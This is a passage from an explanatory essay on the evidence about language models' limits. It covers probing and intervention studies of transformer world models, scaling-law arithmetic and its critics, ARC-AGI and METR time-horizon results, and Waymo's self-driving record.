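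A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. To find out, researchers intervene, which means that they change the activations and watch the output. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, did this with the same taxi network. They chose pairs of intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves to reach it. With the taxi at X, they changed the activations at one layer:

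h ← h + 1.5u(T) − 1.5u(X)

Here u(T) is the average activation at T minus the average over all intersections. After the change, the network chose the move that was right for T in 93% of 200 cases. It never chose that move without the change, and chose it 8% of the time when the change used a random intersection instead of T.

### Networks with a general method

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves, without showing it a board or the rules. They could still use probes to read the positions of the discs from its activations. When they changed the activations to flip a disc, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. This worked even for boards that cannot arise in play, as *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) notes in its review of the evidence.

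Later results were more mixed. Vafa and colleagues found in 2024 that a network trained on randomly generated Othello games passed their consistency test, while one trained on championship games failed it. In 2025 they trained networks on new tasks that depended on the board, and checked how similarly each network treated two games that had reached the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer with earlier Othello training scored 0.70 and one without it scored 0.71. So a network can have a representation of the board that affects its moves but doesn't help it learn new tasks that depend on the board.

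The clearest example of a general algorithm comes from modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that added numbers on a clock with 113 positions. They trained it on about 30% of the possible pairs. At first it only memorised them, but much later it also became accurate on the pairs it had never seen. Inside, the researchers found that the network represented each number by the sines and cosines of angles, and combined them using the identity

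cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

In effect, it gave each possible answer c the score

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over a few values of k

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. With a single k, some wrong answer would score 0.998, but with several values of k, no wrong answer can score close to 1 on all of them. Accuracy collapsed when the researchers removed these frequencies, but not when they removed all the others.

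This shows that a transformer can learn a general method from examples, though only for this task, and the network cannot add on a clock with 114 positions.

Researchers can also miss a network's world model by looking for the wrong kind. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a transformer on the steps of Sudoku solutions. It represented the board by rows, columns and boxes, the units that the rules of Sudoku apply to, rather than cell by cell, as a person might expect. They also found individual neurons that detected when only one digit was still possible in a particular cell.

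### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Ordinary language models seem to do arithmetic quite differently. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four of them, including two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find which components mattered, they copied activations from a run on a different prompt into one component at a time and measured how the probabilities of the two prompts' answers changed. In the smaller Llama 3, the components they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these prompts. Within the layers that produced the answer, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough.

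Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the important neurons as simple rules, which together they called a "bag of heuristics". One neuron, for instance, was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it made those answers more likely. Several crude rules like this can combine to give a precise answer. Suppose one neuron makes results from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for results from 130 to 165, and a third for numbers ending in 8. The only number in all three groups is 158, the correct answer. The bag of heuristics appeared early in training and gradually became more like its final form.

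This is good evidence about how those four models did short sums. It doesn't show that transformers must do arithmetic this way, since the clock network was also a transformer. The difference may come from training. The clock network was trained repeatedly on one task, while in a language model's training data, sums are scattered through text on other subjects.

The study also covered only answers that the models produced as a single token. A model that writes out its working can add long numbers digit by digit. Each step involves one of 200 cases (a hundred pairs of digits, with or without a carry), and rules of thumb that cover all of them would be enough for sums of any length, provided the model gets every step right.

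### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The taxi networks are one of the pessimists' best examples. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues trained several transformers on directions between points in Manhattan. One that learned from shortest routes nearly always predicted a legal turn, and found the shortest path for 97% of new trips. But it scored only 10% on the consistency test. When the researchers replaced one turn in a hundred, on average, with the legal turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced one in ten, it fell to 6%.

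They also drew the street map that each network's routes implied. Even the most successful network, which had learned from random walks through the city, produced a map with impossible streets and flyovers. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the network's own error rate, was much more accurate. They concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the real map.

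Beckmann and colleagues examined the random-walk network's activations and found an accurate map. They could identify nearly every intersection from the activations. To test whether the network also encoded the streets, they inserted the activation pattern for one intersection and gave the network a turn to make. The pattern for the correct next intersection grew the most in 77% of cases and was among the top five in 93%. The network also encoded the direction of the destination, like a compass. When the researchers removed this encoding, the turns remained legal but the taxi had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

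Most of the illegal turns happened because the network lost track of its position. It stored 4,516 intersections mainly in 244 dimensions, so their patterns overlapped. Training rides typically began nine moves from the destination, but the trips used to build the strange map had a median length of 32 moves. Late in a long trip, the signal for the true position could weaken until the pattern for another intersection was stronger. These errors are systematic, which may be why random errors did not reproduce the strange map.

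To test this explanation, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move. The share of long trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success in a severe detour test rose from 63% to 72%. The explanation is therefore at least partly right, but many detours still failed even though the researchers were in effect supplying the correct position.

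The result does not extend to all the taxi networks:

| Routes used in training | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | Long trips without an illegal turn | Success with severe detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 13% | 72% | 0% |
| Shortest, with varied distances | 17% | 75% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 91.5% | 63% |

The last two networks have the same design and size, so the large difference between them comes from the training data. The random walks were more varied, but there were also about three times as many of them. The other networks' low figures depend partly on the method, since the 2024 probe found the taxi's position over 90% of the time in both. Still, the failure that seemed to show that transformers don't learn maps came partly from not using a map, and partly from training on routes that reveal little about the streets.

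### Planetary orbits

Vafa and colleagues set a harder test in 2025. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average.) They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

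F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Next, they used software to search for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't even depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

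However, a network can predict orbits without using forces. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained why. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) suspected that the way the 2025 network received its data was also a problem. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and the network started with an unrelated symbol for each bin, so it had to learn which bins were neighbours. Even after the network was trained, a probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86.

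Liu and colleagues fed the coordinates in as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to teach the network to cope with its own errors. They then varied how many past positions it could see. With 100 positions, probes could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, probes could read the force better than the shape, and the R² for force rose to about 0.999. The network that saw 100 positions made better predictions, even though probes read Newton's force from it less accurately.

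A little physics shows why two positions make such a difference. Over a short time Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + (Δt)² × acceleration

The network already has the first two terms, so it only has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can compute gravitational force after training only on orbits, but the researchers could choose a set-up that left it little else to compute because they already knew the law. They also kept the sun's mass fixed and relied on probes, so it is still unclear whether their network would apply the force correctly to a new task, as the 2025 network failed to do.

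### Stating a rule and following it

Language models sometimes explain a rule correctly and then break it. In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4, which described how to compare decimals but said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Zhang argues that this failure reflects an architectural limit, because models develop separate pathways for stating a procedure and for executing it.

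To support this, Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems, each as an explanation, an equation and a short word problem. In the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the explanations formed clusters well away from the equations, while the word problems lay closer to the equations. But explanations and equations also differ in length, vocabulary and style, and a network that encodes any of these differences will separate them. Neither the cluster plot nor the distances between the clusters' averages show that the separation causes mistakes. Researchers could test that by, for example, moving the activations for an equation towards those for the explanation and checking whether the answers change.

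Zhang's theoretical argument has problems too. Zhang assumes that attention can only average the representations it receives, but attention also transforms them, so its output can point in a new direction. Zhang adds that the remaining layers cannot multiply exactly and so must memorise answers. But a network doesn't need to multiply exactly. It only has to give the right token the highest score, and the clock network did this by a general method. Zhang also claims that multiplication is outside TC⁰, the complexity class that limits what transformers can compute in one pass, but multiplication is in TC⁰.

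In places, Zhang blames the combination of architecture and training, and accepts that training on arithmetic alone can improve how a network represents numbers. That would make at least part of the problem an engineering shortfall.

The behaviour is real and resembles that of the taxi network, which had a good map but still lost track of its position. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports a similar gap in frontier reasoning models, which encode new information from a prompt but use it imperfectly.

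### How far the findings reach LeCun's claim

The Othello and taxi networks refute the claim that predicting the next token can never produce an internal model of whatever generated the tokens. But their worlds were tiny, with a finite number of states and fixed rules, and LeCun's main concern is the physical world.

Evidence from ordinary language models is thinner. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that such models encode the geographical coordinates of places. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites this result while arguing that the models are often reactive rather than predictive. Encoding a city's location also differs from predicting what will happen if someone pulls a tablecloth. In the 2024 tests by Vafa and colleagues, GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues fixed all the seats, but it scored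 21% on the consistency test, which compared different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible. GPT-4 is an old model, and this test examined its answers rather than its activations.

V-JEPA 2 shows that a system can use compressed predictions to control a robot, but it doesn't show that a system trained to predict raw data could not do the same. Failing to find a model of physics in one language model wouldn't settle the matter either. Researchers might have looked for the wrong representation, as someone who searched the Sudoku network cell by cell would have done. Even if that language model did lack a model of physics, different training data might produce a different result, as it did for the taxis.

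## Scaling curves and benchmark records

Researchers can take months to find out how a network works, but developers can quickly measure how much it improves with more data or computation. Optimists extend the resulting curves into the future, while pessimists point out that the errors fall slowly.

### What a scaling law predicts

Most scaling laws describe the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the loss falls as a power of the model's size, the amount of data or the computation used in training. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, while the network's depth and width made little difference.

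*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a basic form of the law:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the computation, L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but never goes below, and the exponent α determines how fast the loss above that floor shrinks. The floor exists because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure how a sentence that begins "My favourite colour is" will end.

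*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced DeepMind's model Chinchilla, used separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The fit used more than 400 models, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The fitted floor E was 1.69, about the uncertainty of choosing among five or six equally likely tokens (e^1.69 ≈ 5.4).

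Scaling laws can predict well. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss on a set of the company's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, as *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) recounts. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Chinchilla's formula became less accurate as the gap in computation between the fitted and predicted runs grew. A scaling law summarises past training runs, and no theorem guarantees that it will hold for much larger ones.

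### The price of halving the error

To halve the reducible part of the loss, one has to multiply the computation by m = 2^(1/α), the solution of m^(−α) = 1/2.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Computation needed to halve the reducible part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Simulations that average random samples | 4 times as much |
| 0.154 | Chinchilla's fit | about 90 times |
| 0.1 | The upper end of the early fits for language models | 1,024 times |
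| 0.05 | The early fit for computation | about a million times |

The last figure is misleading for language models. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curves without a term for the floor, the loss that no model can remove, so their exponent of about 0.05 describes the whole loss. Chinchilla's exponent of 0.154 describes only the loss above the floor.

Even a factor of 90 soon becomes unaffordable. If one training run costs $100 million, a run that halves the reducible loss would cost $9 billion at the same prices, and one that halves it again would cost $810 billion. A small exponent is therefore an economic barrier. The formula doesn't rule out the third run, but there may be nobody willing to pay for it.

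The barrier also applies to only one method, and a new method can have a different curve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation as transformers to reach a fairly high loss, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The advantage of transformers grew with scale, so the change of design made the curve steeper. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, appeared to reduce computation by the same factor at every scale. A steeper curve matters more in the long run, since doubling the exponent reduces the factor of extra computation needed to halve the loss to its square root, for example from a million to a thousand.

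The slope of a scaling curve may come partly from language itself. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts that the exponent of the data-scaling curve is γ/(2β), where γ describes how fast the next token becomes easier to predict as the context gets longer, and β describes how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with distance. The curves of trained models were consistent with this prediction. If it holds generally, a better network design would not steepen the data-scaling curve much, and developers would have to train on a different kind of data to do so.

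### Coveney and Succi's wall

In *The wall confronting large language models*, the computational scientists Coveney and Succi (2025) use the small exponents to argue that making language models reliable enough for science is "intractable by any reasonable measure". They treat the loss as if it were the error of a computer simulation. With an exponent of 0.5, reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as much computation. With 0.1, which they consider generous, it takes ten billion times as much, and with 0.05, 10²⁰ times as much.

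The word "wall" in their title is a little misleading, because they define a wall as a point beyond which more resources make results worse, and they say that language models are "wall-free, for now". They argue instead that progress takes too many resources to continue.

They also suggest a cause. A network's layers can turn well-behaved random inputs into outputs with occasional extreme values, and estimating the average of such outputs accurately takes far more samples. In one of their examples, the spread is 100 times larger than usual, so the same accuracy takes 10,000 (100²) times as many samples. They present this only as a likely mechanism, and their worked example of a network has two neurons.

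A weakness of the argument is that a small fall in the loss can accompany a large fall in the rate of mistakes on a task. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum. A model that guesses among ten digits has an average loss of 2.3 on those tokens, and a model that can add has a loss of zero. Learning to add therefore reduces the overall loss by only 0.0023, but raises the score on sums from 10% to 100%. Coveney and Succi accept that the loss is an imperfect measure of quality, but their forecast depends on treating it as the error.

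Critics also objected that the small exponents came from ignoring the floor. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, reply that a floor doesn't help. Let p be the floor's share of the loss at the smallest scale, and suppose the rest falls with an exponent of 1/3, roughly as in Chinchilla's fit. The floor then dominates once the scale N is well above

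((1 − p)/p)³

which is 729 if p is 10% and about 970,000 if p is 1%. Beyond that point, the total loss barely falls.

The algebra is right, but it does not show that the models are still making avoidable mistakes. A model that predicts fair coin tosses as well as possible has a loss of 0.69 at any size, and its curve is flat because it has nothing left to learn.

Succi and colleagues make a better argument from a theory by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, in which the exponent is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the data. Succi and colleagues put d at about 100 for language models, which would make the exponent 0.04. Halving the error would then take about 34 million times as many resources. However, the derivation assumes that the network approximates a smooth function piece by piece, so it may not apply to a network that finds a short general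 rule, as the one that learned clock arithmetic did.

A task can have a predictable answer even when the text is unpredictable. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the prompt removes. If the output has ten bits of uncertainty and the prompt removes eight, the ceiling is 80%. Formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified programs have a ceiling of 100%. Factual questions may have a lower ceiling, which a search tool can raise, while creative writing always stays below 100% because readers want different things. In Majumdar's comparison of benchmarks, the mathematics tests that no longer separated the best models had near-perfect top scores, while most writing tests had top scores well below the maximum.

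### More computation at answer time

Coveney and Succi excluded reasoning models from their argument, although they thought agents built from language models were highly unlikely to be exempt from it. One of their examples was GPT-4.5, which cost users 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o but was not substantially better at mathematics and science. By then, developers were already getting larger gains in those subjects from reasoning models, which use more computation for each answer.

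The simplest way to use more computation at answer time is to try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. With p at 1%, a hundred attempts succeed 63% of the time and five hundred succeed 99% of the time. Over a set of problems, progress is slower because the hard ones remain. For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failure is

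∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

so doubling the number of attempts roughly halves the failures. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines such power laws for mathematics and programming. Their exponents depend on how many problems the model almost never solves. Extra attempts also help only if something, such as a program that runs tests, can recognise the right answer.

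These methods have their own scaling curves. They don't change Coveney and Succi's arithmetic about next-word training, but that arithmetic no longer predicts how well the whole system will perform.

### ARC-AGI from version 1 to version 3

François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to expose an ability that he thought scaling would not supply. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised solutions should be of little use. The first two versions are static puzzles, while version 3 is interactive, as ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* explains. (Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, the non-profit organisation that runs the tests.)

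| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| 1 | December 2024 | Preview of OpenAI's o3 | 87.5% |
| 1 | Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% |
| 2 | 2025 | Best entry in the ARC Prize competition | 24% |
| 2 | Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% |
| 3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30% |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
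| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

The scores are not all comparable. Competition entries, for instance, had to run on limited hardware. But the early scores are what Chollet would have expected, since four years of larger models raised the score by only five points. A reasoning model then raised it by about eighty.

The o3 result also shows a small exponent. With a limited budget, o3 scored 75.7%, and with 172 times as much computation it scored 87.5%. That roughly halved the failures, from 24.3% to 12.5%, which gives an exponent of about 0.13. On that trend, reaching 98% would have taken more than a million times the computation used to reach 87.5%, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro did it for about 52 cents a puzzle.

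*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes some competitive entries that used networks with only seven million parameters and no earlier training on text. They adapted the refinement loop, in which a system writes a candidate solution for one puzzle and repeatedly improves it using feedback, by applying the same process to the network's weights. Their success supports Chollet's view that method matters more than scale. It also makes a high score on the first two versions of the benchmark poor evidence of general intelligence, since nobody would attribute general intelligence to such a small network.

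### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. People can solve all the games, but not necessarily every person can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%.

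The standard harness treats all models alike and lets them choose which notes to carry forward. In July, OpenAI complained that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised long conversations instead of losing the beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

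OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize then tested the next model both ways. The table gives some results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Provider Adapter is the harness that preserves reasoning and summarises.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
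| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. It also corrects a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

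According to ARC Prize's description, the adapter manages memory and does not supply hints about the games, so 99.9% is fair evidence about a model that can remember its own reasoning. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that some researchers attribute the record to heavy prompt optimisation, but ARC Prize's description doesn't support that. The 62.7% score measures how well the model does when it has to put everything worth remembering into visible notes. Pessimists should also be careful with the July score, because it measured the harness as well as the model.

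### What became of Chollet's claim

Chollet's claim has not held for every class of system, but it still stands for networks trained only to predict text. GPT-4o's score of 5% is consistent with it. Astra is not a counterexample, even with its reasoning effort set to none, because OpenAI also trained it with reinforcement learning. Nobody knows how well a network of Astra's size would do if it were trained only to predict text, and companies have little reason to train one.

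If the claim covers every system built around a language model, the scores refute it for the abilities these tests measure. Chollet accepted that o3 was a real advance, but argued that more computation alone would not have got GPT-4 there. That is a reasonable defence of what he said about scaling, but a weaker defence of calling language models a dead end, since developers reached these scores by adding to language models.

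ARC Prize also reports that one of its own predictions failed. Before launching version 3, its researchers expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it solved. In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

The way Astra played gives critics of pure pattern-matching some support. It wrote itself compact notes in an invented algebra, with entries such as "extend8 to3", and when it could run code, it built maze solvers and programs that checked its predictions. Chollet and Marcus have long argued that general reasoning needs something like programs and symbols, though in this case nobody had to build the notation into the system by hand.

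It is still unclear whether any of this amounts to AGI. Brockman suggested at Astra's launch that people may look back on the model as the arrival of AGI. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it said when it launched version 3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations in the real world. Each version has also lasted less time than the one before. Version 1 lasted about five years before a system came close to solving it, while version 3 lasted about six months. An optimist can take this as a sign that few barriers are left, while a pessimist can reply that test designers have twice found a new gap in what AI can do when they looked for one.

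### Going beyond the training data

Critics often say that language models can only reproduce or blend what was in their training data. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, turn this into a formal limit. They argue that a model cannot generate valid scientific data when a task requires any of the following:

- extrapolation outside the convex hull of the training data (the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all of them)
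- causal reasoning that the model did not learn from those data
- information from after the training ended

The test used a short circuit with diodes. A language model wrote scripts that generated readings for it, first from basic facts and then from the full experimental procedure. The made-up voltages, currents and resistances satisfied Ohm's law almost exactly, while real measurements deviated from it by several thousandths of an ohm. With the full procedure, the readings also stayed at voltages where the diodes' characteristic behaviour doesn't appear.

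This experiment on one circuit shows that a model's made-up readings can't replace measurements, but a physicist who had never touched the circuit would have to make them up too. The convex hull of the training data is also a poor boundary between interpolation and extrapolation. In 2021 Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and LeCun showed that when data have more than about a hundred dimensions, new examples almost always fall outside the hull, so by that standard a network that recognises a new photograph has usually extrapolated.

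Open mathematical problems are a better test, because the training data cannot contain a solution that nobody has found. In 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. A cap set is a collection of points with no three in a line, in this case on a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. Two points determine the third on their line, so a computer can confirm the result by checking 130,816 pairs. A language model proposed programs, and other software scored them and selected the best for further work. Coveney and Succi recommend this division of labour, so the result shows that a system of the kind they endorse can improve on a mathematical record.

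Claims that AI has solved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős have needed more care. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, explained that he had marked them "open" because he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing solutions through a useful search of the published literature. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI tools had solved another problem, number 728, more or less on their own. Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, had verified the argument.

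Other results rest more on what companies say. OpenAI states that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which says that if a network stays connected when any one link is cut, some collection of loops covers each link exactly twice. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* says that Astra has already helped to solve long-standing open problems. Outsiders can check a proof more easily than most company claims, but they still need to check it.

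The same announcement gives Astra a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems whose answers are known but unpublished. The outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that Epoch AI, which runs the test, had measured 97.6%, so the result doesn't depend only on OpenAI's word. When that tier appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, on an earlier version of the set. Coveney and Succi published their paper that same month, and it was badly wrong as a guide to what systems built on language models would soon do in mathematics.

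The verified results show that systems with language models can produce correct work that is absent from their training data. They do not rule out that such systems only recombine known techniques, which is how Quattrociocchi and colleagues discount the mathematical successes. However, most theorems people prove also combine known techniques, so critics who rely on this distinction should name a result that would count as more than recombination.

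### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation in California, introduced another kind of trend in 2025. Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and ran models on the same tasks. They then fitted a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In simplified form, the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person and b is the steepness of the curve. The model has a 50% chance of success when t equals h, so h is its 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how long the task takes a person, not how long the model works.

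For 80% success, (t/h)^b has to equal 1/4. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR's first results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fit this well, with about an hour at 50% and a quarter of an hour at 80%. (A constant error rate per minute of work would give a similar ratio, about a third.) The gap widens quickly at higher standards. This is the curve for a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours:

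| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 99% | about 10 minutes |

Optimists are accurate when they say that this model can do two days of skilled work, and so are pessimists when they say that nobody can rely on it for more than ten minutes.

METR originally found that the 50% horizon, the length of task that models complete half the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that rate holds and the curve relating success to task length stays equally steep, the 80% horizon reaches any given length 14 months after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon reaches it nearly four years after the 50% horizon. Unreliability would then be an engineering shortfall with a roughly predictable end. But the steepness might change, and the 99% figure comes from the edge of the curve, where testers would need hundreds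 of tasks to measure a 1% failure rate. Horizons measured on automatically scored software tasks may also be a poor guide to performance on messier work.

### Smooth growth and full marks

A smooth curve gives little warning of a ceiling. Suppose that time horizons would double regularly for ever if nothing stopped them, but that some unknown limit will hold them below 1,000 hours. If E is the unlimited value, a simple curve with this ceiling is

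E / (1 + E/1,000)

When unlimited growth would have produced a horizon of 50 hours, this curve gives 47.6 hours, a difference of about 5%, which is too small to notice in measurements of this kind. Years of regular doubling would therefore look almost the same with or without the ceiling. The trend is still good evidence about the next doubling or two, which is often enough to support a claim about a milestone.

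A verified score near 100% shows that an AI system can do the tasks in the test, to the test's standard and with the harness used, but it isn't evidence about abilities the test leaves out. Once a test is saturated, it can't measure further progress, so a flat line at the top doesn't show that models have stopped improving.

A plateau below a benchmark's maximum score may also reflect a limit of the models, a harness that discards their reasoning, or mistakes in the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, so before then models could have lost marks for correct answers.

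## Evidence from systems in use

Systems in use provide evidence that benchmarks do not, especially about failures that persist despite well-funded attempts to fix them. A company that sells a service cannot choose the tasks its customers bring, mistakes can injure people or lose money, and the company has strong reasons to fix whatever goes wrong.

A failure that lasts for years is better evidence of a barrier than one that somebody found last month. Suppose that engineers have a chance h of fixing a mere shortfall in any given year. If the failure is still there after t years, the odds that a barrier is responsible have grown by a factor of

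1 / (1 − h)ᵗ

If the odds start even and h is 20%, the probability of a barrier is about 50.5% after a month and 90% after ten years. If h is 5%, it is only 63% after ten years. Anyone who expects a quick repair is therefore likely to mistake a slow one for a barrier, as the history of driverless cars shows.

### Demonstrations and missed dates

In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of a 2,849-mile trip across the United States, while researchers worked the accelerator and brake. In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. The best one covered about 7 miles of a course more than 140 miles long. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course.

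Google started its own self-driving car project in 2009 and later turned it into a company, Waymo. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within five years. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, about three years after Brin's deadline. Elon Musk promised in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis within a year or so, but neither happened.

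The missed dates were strong evidence of a barrier to driverless cars only for people who had trusted those dates. Someone who applied the formula above in 2019, fifteen years after the desert race, would have been 97% sure of a barrier with h at 20%, and 68% sure with h at 5%.

### The rare-event problem

The usual explanation for the delay is that driving is mostly easy but full of rare surprises. As an illustration, suppose there are a thousand kinds of unusual situation, and each occurs once in ten million miles on average. A car then meets one of them about every 10,000 miles. A single trip of 2,849 miles has a 75% chance of including none, so an impressive demonstration says little about them. Even long testing misses many:

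| Miles driven | Kinds of situation never met |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 90% |
| 10 million | 37% |
| 100 million | 0.005% |

Real situations differ in how rare they are, so some always remain that no car has met.

People haven't met most of these situations either, but they can usually work out what to do. They also learn from far less driving. Transformer compares the 50 supervised hours that a learner needs in Florida with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's model has driven, plus billions in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's model has driven more than 130,000 times as far, even without the simulation. This ratio exaggerates the difference, because a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how people and objects move. It still supports the complaint that these systems learn inefficiently, but it doesn't show whether they can eventually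 drive well.

### Waymo's record in 2026

The number of paid rides grew quickly:

| Date | Waymo rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 |
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |

The 2023 and 2025 figures come from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, which extrapolated the trend to a million rides a week by early 2026. The other two figures come from Liberal.gr's *Waymo* and show that the extrapolation was about double the actual number. SFist (2026) reports that Waymo hoped to reach a million rides a week by the end of 2026.

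In September 2026 Waymo published an analysis of 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. The company calculated that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction was 95%.

Waymo has an interest in these figures, but Quartz (2026) reports that the research behind the company's safety claims has passed peer review. The article also notes analysts' reservation that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The record is also too short to conclude much from deaths alone. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles of driving, so average human drivers would cause only about three in 270 million miles.

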